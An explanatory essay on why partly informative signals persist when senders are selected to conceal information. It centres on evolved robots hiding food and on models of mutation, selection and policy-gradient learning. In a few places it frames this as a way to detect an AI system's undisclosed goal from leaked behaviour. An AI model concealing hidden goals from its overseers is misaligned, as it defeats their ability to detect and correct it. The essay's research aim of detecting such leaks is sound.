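# Partly honest signals under selection for concealment: why they persist and what they can reveal

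## What is a partly honest signal, and how is its information measured?

Animals, robots and trained computer programs often hold information that others could use against them. For example, a bird that has found seed eats less of it once the flock arrives. When revealing information is harmful, selection or training should favour individuals that reveal less, but observers can often still learn something by watching them. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, bred simulated robots that competed for food. The robots evolved to hide the food from one another, but after 500 generations their lights still gave some information about where it was.

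A partly honest signal is often misleading, but on average it changes a receiver's beliefs in the right direction if the receiver knows how often each signal goes with each state of the world. A leak is the information about a hidden state that an observer can still extract from an agent under pressure to conceal it. The hidden state may be the location of food, an animal's readiness to fight, or an undisclosed goal that steers an AI system. Whether a leak could reliably be used to detect such a goal depends on why the leak persists.

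### Cues, signals and conflicts of interest

A forager that has found a patch of food is a sender, an agent with private information, and the animals around it that observe it and respond are receivers. Even if the forager doesn't call or display, its presence at the food shows the others where to go. *The effect of social connections on the discovery*, a study of birds searching for hidden food patches, describes how one bird's presence can reveal where a patch is and how good it is, and how the birds that join it then increase the competition there.

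The forager's presence is a cue, something that informs others although selection did not favour it for informing them. *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* gives another example, the carbon dioxide in a person's breath, which leads a mosquito to a meal but does not benefit the person. By contrast, a signal affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receivers' response evolved too. This definition comes from the biologist Thom Scott-Phillips, and *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* adopts it. A push is not a signal because it can move another animal without an evolved response. Some researchers also require a signal to benefit both sides, but that would exclude bluffs, so the wider definition suits conflicts of interest better.

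A cue can turn into a signal. Once a forager loses food to the crowd it attracts, selection acts on any inherited difference in how conspicuously foragers feed. The resulting behaviour exists because of its effect on receivers, even if it leaves them with less information.

*Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) offers one way to measure how far the interests of sender and receiver conflict, which is to compare how the two would rank the receiver's possible actions in each state of the world. They have complete common interest if their rankings agree in every state, and complete conflict if the rankings are reversed in every state. Many cases lie between these extremes. In the robots' arena, at most eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other away from the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing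 its place.

### Selection, mutation and learning

Suppose foragers differ in how much they show and their offspring inherit the difference. Foragers that show less eat more and leave more offspring, so their share of the population grows. Under the replicator equation, the standard equation for this, a type's share x changes at the rate x(f − F), where f is the type's fitness and F is the population's average fitness. Mutation works against selection because random copying errors keep producing showy foragers. The population can settle at a mutation-selection balance, where selection removes a harmful trait as fast as mutation restores it. Mutation was frequent in the robot experiment. Each generation descended from the best 20% of 1,000 robots, and each of the 264 bits in a robot's genome had a 1% chance of mutating, so a robot had between two and three changes on average. In *The Evolution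 of Communication in Robot Societies*, the doctoral thesis behind the experiment, Mitri (2009) remarks that simply optimizing the senders' strategy would have led to no signalling at all.

Reinforcement learning is the counterpart of selection in trained agents. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the learning rule makes the better-rewarded actions more probable. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an action's probability corresponds to a type's share of the population, and its expected reward corresponds to fitness. For some simple learning rules, the replicator equation is the exact limit as the learning steps become very small. Many methods also give the agent a small bonus for varying its behaviour, so that it keeps exploring, and this bonus acts as mutation. If an agent has two actions, and the expected reward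 for the informative one is s lower than for the silent one, a bonus of strength τ (the "temperature") leads it to choose the informative action with probability 1/(1 + e^(s/τ)). That probability is 12% when s is twice τ, and 0.7% when s is five times τ.

Something like mutation can appear even without the bonus. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly in the direction of higher reward. It splits the change in behaviour into a replicator term, proportional to the learning rate, and a mutation term, proportional to the square of the learning rate, which pushes the agent away from always doing the same thing. The mutation term also grows with the noise in the rewards, so it matters most where rewards are noisy and one action is barely better than another. All these results assume that the agent can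 adjust the probability of each action separately, but in a large neural network the outputs share most of their parameters, so changing one can alter another.

### Entropy, mutual information and the index I

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a hidden state X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over all the possible values. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and greatest when all values are equally likely. For four equally likely directions it is log 4, which is 1.39 with natural logarithms, or 2 bits with logarithms to base 2.

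Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Let Y be what the observer sees. Then

MI(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once the observer has seen Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and then even a perfect observer learns nothing about X from Y.

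Mitri and colleagues turned this into an index for their robots, which could light up in blue and had cameras with a view all round. At each moment until a robot reached the food, they divided its view into four quarters and ranked the quarters by how much blue light the robot saw in each. They then counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. The four proportions have an entropy H, and the index is

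I = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

with Hmax = 1.39. If the food lies equally often in all four quarters, H equals Hmax and I is 0. If it always lies in the same rank, I is 1.

Here is an invented case between those extremes.

| Quarter of the view | How often the food is there (p) | −p log p |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest | 50% | 0.347 |
| Second | 25% | 0.347 |
| Third | 15% | 0.285 |
| Darkest | 10% | 0.230 |
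| Sum | 100% | 1.208 |

I is therefore (1.386 − 1.208)/1.386, or about 0.13. Even with this little information, a robot that always headed for the brightest quarter would choose correctly half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it guessed.

The same numbers illustrate what "partly honest" means. Before looking, a well-informed robot gives each quarter a 25% chance of holding the food. After looking, it gives them 50, 25, 15 and 10%, from brightest to dimmest. The food is in the brightest quarter 50% of the time, and the probability the robot assigns to the true location then doubles. The food is in the second-brightest quarter 25% of the time, and that probability stays the same. In the remaining 25% of cases, it falls. On average, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true location rises by 0.178. If the food is initially equally likely to lie in any direction, this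 average gain is the mutual information between the food's direction and the brightness ranking, and I is that quantity as a fraction of its maximum.

The index measures predictability, not honesty. If the food always lay in the darkest quarter, the index would be 1, because a receiver that knew the pattern could go straight there. Consistent lying is therefore a poor way to conceal something from an experienced observer. Behaviour conceals the hidden state from such an observer when it does not vary with that state at all.

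A low I is also weak evidence of concealment, because it includes moments when a robot sees no light and so learns little, however reliable the light is at other times. Mitri computed a second measure, reliability, with the same formula, but only over moments when a robot could see some blue light. In groups of genetically identical robots, which had no reason to hide food from one another, the average I was 0.16 and the average reliability was 0.36.

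The measure I can also miss part of a leak, because it uses only the ranking of the four quarters at a single moment, whereas an observer might use the exact brightness or follow the lights over time. Summarizing an observation can lose information about the hidden state but cannot add any (the data processing inequality). The full camera image therefore carries at least as much information about the food's direction as the ranking does. If I is zero, the ranking carries no information about the direction, but the full image still might.

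### Dependence, use and harm

People who call a signal informative may mean that it depends on the hidden state, that a receiver uses it, or that it reveals something the sender would have done better to conceal. A signal can have some of these properties without having all of them.

A signal can depend on the state even if no receiver uses it. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore consider the information the signals carry and also measure the mutual information between the state and the receiver's acts. If receivers can learn about the state only through the signal, their acts cannot carry more information about the state than the signal does, and may carry none.

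Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found a clear case in early neural-network agents, described in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Pairs of agents played simple games in which each could send a free message before acting. The messages predicted the senders' next actions, with mutual information of 0.202 between message and action in the smallest games. This was still 0.198 when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so that sending could have no effect. It fell to 0.028 when each agent used separate networks for messages and actions. In a shared network, the internal layers had learned to group situations by the action they called for, and the messages reflected that grouping because they were produced from the same layers. Lowe and colleagues call it "positive signaling" when a message depends on what the sender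 observes or does, and "positive listening" when it changes the receiver's behaviour. Their agents showed positive signaling with almost no positive listening. The agents were under no pressure to conceal anything, so the result shows how a leak can arise but not whether it would survive such pressure.

A signal that receivers use may still do the sender no harm. Laidre (2006), in *Manipulation without mind-reading*, studied mandrills in Gabon that found food away from their usual feeding cage. The discoverers gave only soft grunts, and they ate substantially more when fewer group mates were present. Mandrills that arrived later called loudly, and more group mates arrived when there was more calling. Laidre suggests that the newcomers created a diversion that let the callers reach food the discoverer had monopolized. On this account, releasing information about the food would leave the discoverer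 with less to eat but help a later arrival get some.

The robot experiment had a separate measure for each of these meanings. The index I measured dependence. To measure use, the experimenters placed a robot near a stationary one with its light on and counted how often it approached and how often it retreated. To measure harm, they correlated how often robots lit up near the food with how well those robots performed. Concealment pressure is the loss of fitness or reward that an agent suffers for being informative. It requires all three conditions, meaning that the signal depends on the state, receivers respond to it, and their response hurts the sender.

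### Why a leak might last

One possible explanation is that the pressure to conceal weakens as the signal becomes less informative. Receivers gain less by responding to the signal, and a sender then loses less by being informative. Mutation or exploration can restore a little information as fast as the weakened pressure removes it. Better optimization might eliminate this remaining information, since no one gains from keeping it.

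The leak may also be part of a stable equilibrium. In a hybrid equilibrium, some senders are honest, others bluff, and receivers respond only part of the time, so neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a game in which a child can signal need to a parent. Populations were far more likely to evolve partial honesty than complete honesty maintained by signals that reduce the sender's fitness. A leak with this cause may persist even if both sides optimize better.

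The remaining candidate is the need to act. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent that an owl can hear moving on the forest floor. The rodent can change its gait or avoid noisy ground, but it cannot move silently. Similarly, according to *Interspecific acoustic recognition in two European bat communities*, bats give a "feeding buzz" only immediately before they attack prey, so a hunting bat also reveals to its neighbours where the insects are. Such an agent can leak less information, but it can stop leaking it only by giving up its task.

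All three would look much the same on a graph of I over time, with a fall followed by a plateau, where the leak stops shrinking measurably. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something, such as the mutation rate, the receivers' freedom to respond, or what the sender must do to earn its reward.

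## What happened when robots were selected to hide food from one another?

Mitri and colleagues put ten simulated robots at random positions in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both sources glowed red and were visible from everywhere. Robots could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under a source and detecting its colour with sensors on their undersides.

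A trial lasted one minute, or 1,200 time steps. A robot gained a point for every step it spent at the food and lost one for every step at the poison. It lost no points for emitting blue light. Other robots could benefit from following that light if it showed from a distance which red source was the food. But only eight robots could fit at the food, so a robot there did better if the others did not follow its light.

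Each robot had a simple controller with eleven inputs. One detected food, one detected poison, eight measured red and blue light in the four quarters of the robot's view, and one was constant. Every input connected directly to three outputs, which set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the light on or off. The strengths of these 33 connections were the robot's genes. The light had 11 genes of its own, so a robot, unlike the rodent on the forest floor, could go dark through a mutation that didn't change how it moved.

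The robots foraged in 100 groups of ten. After ten trials, the experimenters selected the top fifth by individual score and assigned their offspring to new groups at random. A robot's companions were therefore not its close relatives, and helping them find food did not spread its own genes. The experimenters ran 20 separate lines, each starting from random genes, for 500 generations. The experiment ran in a physics simulation, but Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had transferred evolved genomes to real robots in an earlier study with nearly the same design, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), and the real robots behaved as they had in simulation.

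### Random light became a cue

In a control experiment, each robot's light came on at random half of the time, so a single robot's light carried no information about whether that robot was at the food. But the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, which concentrated their lights around it. From the third generation onwards, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than in the rest of the arena.

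The robots also evolved to respond to blue light. In the test with a stationary lit robot, a robot's score was the number of approaches minus the number of retreats, divided by the number of tests. After generation 9 the robots were significantly attracted to the light, scoring 0.2 on average over the rest of the experiment.

Selection could not change when these robots lit up, so their light remained a cue. The control therefore gives a baseline for how much robots reveal about the food's location by gathering there when they have no way to hide it.

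### The light dimmed near the food but did not go out

In the main experiment, the robots' genes controlled the light. The first robots again lit up about half the time in every part of the arena. The index I is 0 when blue light gives no clue to the food's direction. As the robots evolved to find food better, I rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. The robots then evolved to light up less, especially near the food. I fell steeply until generation 46, and from generation 23 it was significantly lower than in the control. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

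Information fell at first, then levelled off after about 50 to 100 generations and was still above zero at generation 500. Attraction to blue light changed more slowly. It rose until generation 36, declined until about generation 200, and averaged 0.06 from generation 36 to the end, under a third of its level in the control.

By the last generations, a robot at the food had its light on about 12% of the time, less often than robots elsewhere. A robot's light being on was therefore evidence that it was *not* at the food. The robots were still attracted to blue light, because so many of them gathered at the food that even their infrequent lights together made the area bright. An observer watching one robot at a time would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one who saw only the total brightness.

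The plateau may not be a true lower limit. In the 2007 runs, which used 30 genes instead of 33 and less recombination, Floreano and colleagues found that attraction to blue light was still decreasing significantly over the last 200 generations. Attraction is not the same as information, but its continued decline suggests that the system had not fully settled.

### Why the robots did not go completely dark

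Mitri and colleagues argue that selection for concealment weakened until mutation balanced it, producing the plateau. As robots light up less near the food, their attraction to blue light weakens, so lighting up there does less harm. If the light happens to become more informative again, attraction to it strengthens, and so does selection for concealment.

To test this, the experimenters calculated concealment pressure in each generation from how lighting up near the food related to performance. They then checked whether this pressure was stronger when the robots were more attracted to light. The correlation was positive but weak, averaging 0.13, and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines.

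This is weak support. With 500 generations per line, a correlation of about 0.09 would be statistically significant if the generations were independent observations, but they aren't, because each descends from the last. Attraction and pressure could also have risen and fallen together because both depended on how well the robots foraged. However, the measure of pressure is noisy, so the correlation would understate any real relationship. A more decisive experiment would hold the robots' attraction fixed at a high level and test whether the lights near the food then went out entirely.

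The differences between individual robots are better evidence that selection had become weak. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. In their responses to blue light, about a third (32.6%) avoided it, and 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. If either sending or responding had still mattered much to a robot's score, selection should have removed more of this variety. Mitri and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain why communication varies so much within animal species whose members have conflicting interests.

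In Mitri's thesis, whether a robot mildly approached blue light or mildly avoided it made no detectable difference to how well it fed. Robots with an attraction of 0.09 had the best average score, 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. But robots with any response between −0.29 and 0.37 did not score significantly worse, and that range included 97.7% of the population. Because receivers had so little to gain from the signal, they put little pressure on senders to suppress it, as the explanation requires.

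### A hundred times less mutation

If mutation keeps some lights on, reducing it should turn more of them off. Mitri and colleagues tested this by making mutation and recombination 100 times rarer between generations 250 and 500. They could not do this from the start because populations with so little new variation did not evolve to forage well.

The paper gives the mutation rates as 0.1 and 0.001 per locus, and the thesis gives them as 0.01 and 0.0001. This may only be a difference of units, since a rate of 0.01 per bit is about 0.08 per eight-bit gene. Either way, the reduction is 100-fold. These were the results over the last ten generations:

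| | Normal mutation | 100-fold lower |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time lit near the food | 12% | 8% |
| Concentration of robots near the food | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Information I | – | No significant change (P = 0.48) |
| Attraction to blue light | – | No significant change (P = 0.36) |

The robots lit up a third less near the food, but the amount of information did not measurably fall. Mitri and colleagues explain that with fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food. The larger number of robots made up for each one lighting up less, and the overall signal stayed about the same.

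The rise in concentration looks small, but it may be enough to make up for the loss of a third of the light. For blue light, the paper defines concentration as the density in one area divided by the sum of the densities at the food, at the poison and elsewhere. If the figures for robots follow the same formula, the density of robots at the food went from about five times that of the other two areas combined to about ten times, which would more than make up for the lost light.

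The average of 8% also hides large differences between lines. Its standard deviation across the 20 lines was 0.24. Because a share of time cannot be below zero, so wide a spread around so low an average means that most lines were almost completely dark near the food and a couple produced nearly all the remaining light. Taken at face value, this makes mutation look more important than the drop of a third suggests. It also makes it harder to explain why the information did not change. One possibility is that in the dark lines the food tended to lie in the dimmer part of the view, which the index counts as information just as it counts brightness. The robots' attraction to light might then have persisted only because selection on it was weak and few new mutations arose to change it. At the thesis's lower rate, only about one robot in 38 carried a new mutation in each generation. Measuring I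 and the direction in which the light pointed separately for each line would show whether this happened.

Mutation is therefore only part of the cause of the leak. It helps keep some lights on, but how much those lights reveal also depends on where the robots are, and selection brings them to the food. Better foraging can strengthen the leak while better concealment weakens it. Crowding could amplify whatever blue light remained, but a crowd of completely dark robots would emit none.

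Mitri and colleagues call the outcome a stable equilibrium, by which they mean a balance between mutation and selection. It was not a hybrid equilibrium, in which no sender could gain by changing its behaviour, because a robot that lit up at the food would still have done slightly better, on average, by going dark. The robots could also go dark without giving up their task, and most did. The best explanation for the remaining leak is that selection against it had weakened, and that the crowd at the food strengthened the signal that was left.

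### Concealment or deception?

Floreano and colleagues described these robots' behaviour as deceptive. In their runs, unrelated robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of 20 lines robots were still attracted to blue light. They suggested that lighting up elsewhere had evolved to draw competitors away. The idea spread with press coverage such as Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. In the thesis, Mitri concluded instead that the robots were concealing information by suppressing their signals.

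Mitri's thesis counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver would have been better off not perceiving it. By that standard, the evidence is mixed. The robots that scored best were slightly attracted to blue light, which fits concealment. But groups of unrelated robots scored 4.7% lower than groups whose lights the experimenters had disabled. Mitri attributes this loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to light, whose average score was 0.01. However, so few robots would lower the average by only about 2%, which doesn't explain the whole loss.

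### Related robots told one another where the food was

The robots concealed the food because each competed for itself. Floreano and colleagues varied this competition across four treatments, with 20 lines each. Groups had either ten unrelated robots or ten identical ones, and the experimenters selected either the best individuals or all the members of the best groups. Being able to light up improved performance in the three treatments where the robots were identical, selected as groups, or both (by 7.1% to 16.7%, according to Mitri's thesis). Only unrelated robots selected as individuals did worse with lights than without.

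Cooperation produced two different signals. When identical robots were selected as groups, 12 lines evolved to light up near the food and 8 near the poison. Lines that lit up near the food scored higher, averaging about 260 points against 197, but no line switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A sender that changed its signal before the receivers changed their response would have misled its own group. A communication system can therefore persist even though a better one exists, but this differs from a case in which a sender gives away information it would do better to hide.

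In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested degrees of relatedness between these extremes. They used groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and selected the best individuals throughout. By mixing clones in different proportions, they set the chance that a receiver was the sender's clone at 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1, and ran 30 lines at each level. Reliability, measured by the index *I* only at moments when a robot could see some blue light, rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and performance also rose up to a relatedness of 0.75.

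One control group of robots could not see blue light. Their genes still controlled when they lit up, but no robot could respond, so lighting up at the food did no harm. Unrelated robots that could see the light evolved significantly less reliable signals than this control group. The two treatments differed only in whether other robots could see the light, so this comparison is the cleanest evidence that pressure to conceal food, rather than some side effect of evolving to forage, reduced the information in the signals.

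How often the robots lit up was a poor guide to how much their light revealed, so counting signals is not enough to find out how much a sender gives away. Overall, related and unrelated robots did not differ significantly in how often they lit up. Among identical robots, lines that lit up more performed better (a correlation of 0.88), while among unrelated robots they performed worse (−0.49). In the low-mutation test, the robots also lit up less near the food without becoming measurably less informative. Deducting 0.04 points for each step with the light on did not change the link between relatedness and reliability.

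Relatedness has a similar effect in bacteria. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes a selection experiment on quorum sensing, in which cells release signal molecules and respond to those of their neighbours. Signalling partly broke down when relatedness was low. Activity of a gene involved in making the signal fell with relatedness, as did production of a secreted enzyme. These results support the link between shared interests and informative signals in living organisms, but the experiment did not test whether some information always survives.

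### Later work

No other group appears to have repeated the concealment experiment. The studies that build on it mostly use robots that cooperate, so they test parts of the explanation but not the plateau.

For a signal to persist, receivers must need the information it carries. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of robots with identical genomes that could detect food only when they drove over it. Each could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could tell which direction the signal came from. When both robots had a compass pointing to the food, they stopped using the signal completely. Without the compass, in a small arena, three runs reached similar scores in different ways. One evolved a signal that referred to the food, another evolved a permanent beacon, and in the third the robots did not use the signal. Only one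 run included the compass, but its result fits the Lausanne account, in which receivers respond to a signal only as long as it helps them. If competing robots had such a compass, lighting up at the food would no longer attract a crowd, and there would be little pressure to hide the light.

Chance also affects which signals evolve. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 populations of cooperating robots for 1,000 generations under identical conditions. Eleven populations used only one colour, to mark the food, and the other nine also used a second colour away from it. The two types began to diverge within the first ten generations. An average over 20 populations can therefore combine quite different outcomes, as it seems to do in the low-mutation test.

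The model in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* suggests that the result may extend beyond robots. In the model, a plant under attack by herbivores can gain by suppressing cues that would help its neighbours defend themselves. Low relatedness and local competition favour suppression, as they did in the robots. But selection often does not favour complete suppression, and in nature it may harm the plant too much or even be impossible, because an attacked plant gives off so many different cues. The robots kept leaking information for a different reason, since they could switch off their light without penalty.

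The robots do not represent any particular animal. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, makes the same point about Floreano and Keller's altruism experiment, which used other robots, but still considers such models valuable for testing and generating hypotheses. An important simplification in the concealment experiment is that robots could see one another only by blue light. A robot that switched off its blue light was therefore nearly invisible, apart from any red light it blocked.

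Information carried by other cues may be harder to hide. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) gave simulated senders a signal whose strength they could vary to tell a receiver which of five sites held food. Both benefited if the receiver found it. The senders hardly varied the signal's strength. Receivers instead relied on when the sender returned to the nest, how long it stayed there, or both, because these already depended on how far away the food was. When the experimenters fixed the signal's strength, performance hardly changed (0.471 against 0.472). When they removed the information in the senders' timing by making them move at a constant speed in one direction, the populations did evolve to use signal strength, but took on average 42 times as many generations to start communicating.

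## Does the pressure to conceal fade before the leak closes?

Mitri and colleagues attribute the robots' plateau to fading pressure to conceal. In their account, as the lights revealed less, other robots responded less, so lighting up at the food did less harm. Whether such a leak is permanent depends on how fast the pressure falls and on what keeps producing leaky senders. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how.

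### A model of fading pressure

Suppose that a share x of senders leaks and the rest stay silent. In each generation, mutation turns a fraction m of the silent senders into leakers, and leaking lowers a sender's fitness by s. The share of leakers then changes per generation by about

m(1 − x) − s·x(1 − x)

The first term is mutation and the second is selection, as in the replicator equation. They cancel at the mutation-selection balance, x = m/s. If m is 0.001 and s is 0.1, 1% of senders leak.

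This assumes that receivers respond just as strongly however few senders leak. If their response falls in proportion to x, selection against leaking is s·x instead of s, and the balance becomes x = √(m/s). With the same numbers, the leak is then 10% instead of 1%. It is also less sensitive to mutation. Cutting m 100-fold reduces the leak from 1% to 0.01% if selection is constant, but only from 10% to 1% if selection weakens as leaking becomes rarer.

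Receivers' attention should fade as leaks become rarer if lights also appear away from the food, because a smaller share of the lights then mark food. If leaks appear at rate x and false lights at rate b, that share is x/(x + b), which is close to x/b when leaks are much rarer than false lights. If robots lit up only at the food, a light would be a sure sign of food however rarely it appeared, and a robot should follow every light it saw. Leaking would then harm the leaker as much as ever. Receivers that seldom meet a leak may also lose the ability to respond, since selection does little to maintain it. Both effects could have occurred in the robots, which lit up more often away from the food than near it. An observer whose attention never fades would keep the pressure to conceal constant.

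### A slow decline can look like a plateau

Without mutation, even fading pressure eventually closes the leak. The share of leakers falls by about s·x² per generation, so if it starts at x₀, after t generations it is roughly

x = 1/(1/x₀ + s·t)

The leak keeps shrinking toward zero, but more and more slowly. With s = 0.1 and a starting leak of 10%, it takes 100 generations to halve, then 200 to halve again, then 400. If the pressure to conceal stayed constant, the leak would halve about every seven generations.

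| Generations without mutation | Leak if the cost is constant | Leak if the cost fades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 6.7% |
| 250 | Practically zero | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.9% |

Over the last 100 of these 1,000 generations, the fading-cost leak falls only from 1.0% to 0.9%. With ordinary measurement noise, an experimenter would probably call that a plateau.

Plotting 1/x against time can distinguish a slow decline from a true balance. The line rises steadily while the leak is closing and levels off at a balance. A stronger test is to start some populations with no leakers. If mutation maintains the leak, it will rise in these populations to the same level it falls to in the others. Experimenters could also hold the receivers' attention at its early, high level. If fading attention was protecting the leak, the leak should then shrink from √(m/s) towards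 m/s.

The robot experiment ran for 250 generations at the lower mutation rate, which in this model would be too short for the leak to settle at its new level. A 100-fold cut in mutation lowers the leak's equilibrium from 10% to 1%, but after 250 generations the leak is still at 3%. It takes about 1,400 generations to come within a tenth of the new equilibrium.

The robots themselves may have needed less time. Their average light near the food fell from 12% to 8%, which would fit a slow decline with s at about 0.017. But with selection that weak, the earlier balance at 12% would require mutation to turn only about one silent robot in 4,000 into a leaker each generation. At the normal mutation rate, more than half the robots had a new mutation in the genes for their light. Unless almost none of these mutations made a robot light up near the food, selection must have been stronger, and 250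 generations should have nearly closed the leak. The leak probably did nearly close in most lines, since a few bright lines seem to account for most of the remaining light. If nearly every robot in those bright lines lit up at the food, selection had few silent robots to favour.

Chance also matters, because real populations are finite. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a trait's disadvantage is smaller than one divided by the number of parents. With 200 parents, as in the robot experiment, that threshold is 0.5%. In the model, the disadvantage of leaking falls below that threshold once x is below 5%. Leakers can then die out by chance, and without mutation they do not return.

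### Exploration and vanishing gradients

In a trained agent, x is the probability that the agent leaks. Many agents give each action a numerical score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Policy-gradient training adjusts these scores. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the resulting equation for how the probabilities change resembles the replicator equation but has an extra factor, the action's own probability. The probability of an already rare action therefore changes very slowly.

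For an agent that either leaks, at a constant penalty s, or stays silent, their equation reduces to

dx/dt = −2s·x²(1 − x)²

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The leak falls roughly as 1/(1/x₀ + 2st). This is the same kind of slow curve as in the fading-pressure model, although here the penalty never fades. A lingering leak in a trained agent is therefore not evidence that its observers have stopped paying attention.

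If the penalty fades in proportion to x, x declines even more slowly, roughly as 1/√(1/x₀² + 4st). With s = 0.1, the leak falls from 10% to 1% by t = 450 under a constant penalty, but only by about t = 25,000 under a fading one.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the 1/t rate comes from the method itself, since the agent's shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t even when the agent knows the exact gradient. A different update rule can avoid this. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), the natural gradient, which rescales each step, recovers the replicator equation. Under a constant penalty, the leak then shrinks exponentially.

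Hennes and colleagues give an example in which a useless action persists. In matching pennies, a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. In their version, a player that learned by policy gradient also had a third action that always lost. Its opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. After the switch, the player's score for the losing action fell so slowly compared with its other scores that the action became more likely. The player's total loss relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. Under Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, this loss stayed constant.

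Mei and colleagues also proved that training with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, converges exponentially fast, but to a policy that gives every action some probability. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extended the result to some agents with continuous states and actions. The bonus therefore sets a real floor on how improbable an action can become, and the agent approaches that floor quickly.

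That floor is much higher if the penalty fades as the leak shrinks. With a bonus of strength τ and a constant penalty of 10τ, the agent leaks 0.005% of the time. If the penalty is instead 10τ·x, where x is the leak rate, the leak settles where x/(1 − x) = e^(−10x), at about 16%. Replacing 10τ with 100τ makes the leak practically zero under the constant penalty and 3.4% under the fading one. Removing the bonus late in training would remove the floor, and the leak would resume its slow decline.

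Gradient noise and training on other tasks that share the same parameters can also restore some leakage. Forced random actions create a minimum level of leakage that no penalty can lower, but that minimum disappears once the agent runs without them.

In practice, agents estimate the gradient from samples of their own behaviour. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that a rarely chosen action receives a large correction when it occurs. But if an agent leaks 0.1% of the time, a batch of 100 samples has only about a 10% chance of containing a leak, so most updates have no leak to penalize.

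Language models have a similar problem. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that when the reward barely varies across a model's possible outputs for a given input, the expected gradient for that input is close to zero. This also holds for PPO, a widely used training method. The standard optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients but doesn't solve the problem, because other inputs still dominate the update. In the two-action example, the reward's standard deviation is s√(x(1 − x)), so it shrinks as the leak closes, and faster if s shrinks too. A developer might get past these limits of ordinary training by collecting rare leaks and training against them.

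### Why are so many mimics imperfect?

Hoverflies are harmless, but many look like stinging wasps or bees. This resemblance, known as Batesian mimicry, protects them from predators. Any visible difference between the fly and its model, the stinging insect, is a leak that can reveal the fly is harmless. Many species are poor mimics, even though predators that exploit these differences create pressure to conceal them.

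Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, review 11 explanations for why mimics remain imperfect. Predators may not see the differences that people see, for example, or mimics may lack the genetic variation to improve. In other explanations, a trade-off makes imperfect mimics fitter than perfect ones. Under relaxed selection, once a mimic looks enough like a wasp, the risk of a sting outweighs the value of a meal, so predators do best to avoid mimics and wasps alike, and further improvement brings the mimic little benefit. Kikuchi and Pfennig found the most support for relaxed selection, but noted that researchers had studied only a few groups of species thoroughly.

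Penney, Hassall and colleagues (2012), in *A comparative analysis of the evolution of imperfect mimicry*, describe relaxed selection almost exactly as in the model above, with the pressure weakening until mutation or weak selection on something else can counter it. They compared 38 hoverfly species, using body measurements and ratings by 21 volunteers. Larger species were better mimics (a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings), even after allowing for shared ancestry. Larger flies make better meals, so predators have more reason to look closely at them.

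This result shows that accuracy may depend on how strong the pressure is, but not that the pressure fades as mimics improve. In the model, a larger s shrinks the leak whether the pressure is constant or fading. Penney and colleagues also could not rule out that mimicry conflicts with other needs, such as keeping warm. Leavey and colleagues (2021) note that an earlier comparison, which did not control for ancestry, found no link between accuracy and body size.

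If selection is weaker on poor mimics, individuals of those species should also vary more, as the robots did. Taylor, Reader and Gilbert (2016), in *Why many Batesian mimics are inaccurate*, found similar variation in most hoverfly species and no link between variation and body size, which counts against relaxed selection. They also found that darker flies were less accurate mimics. Dark colours may help a fly absorb heat, so a more accurate mimic might be colder.

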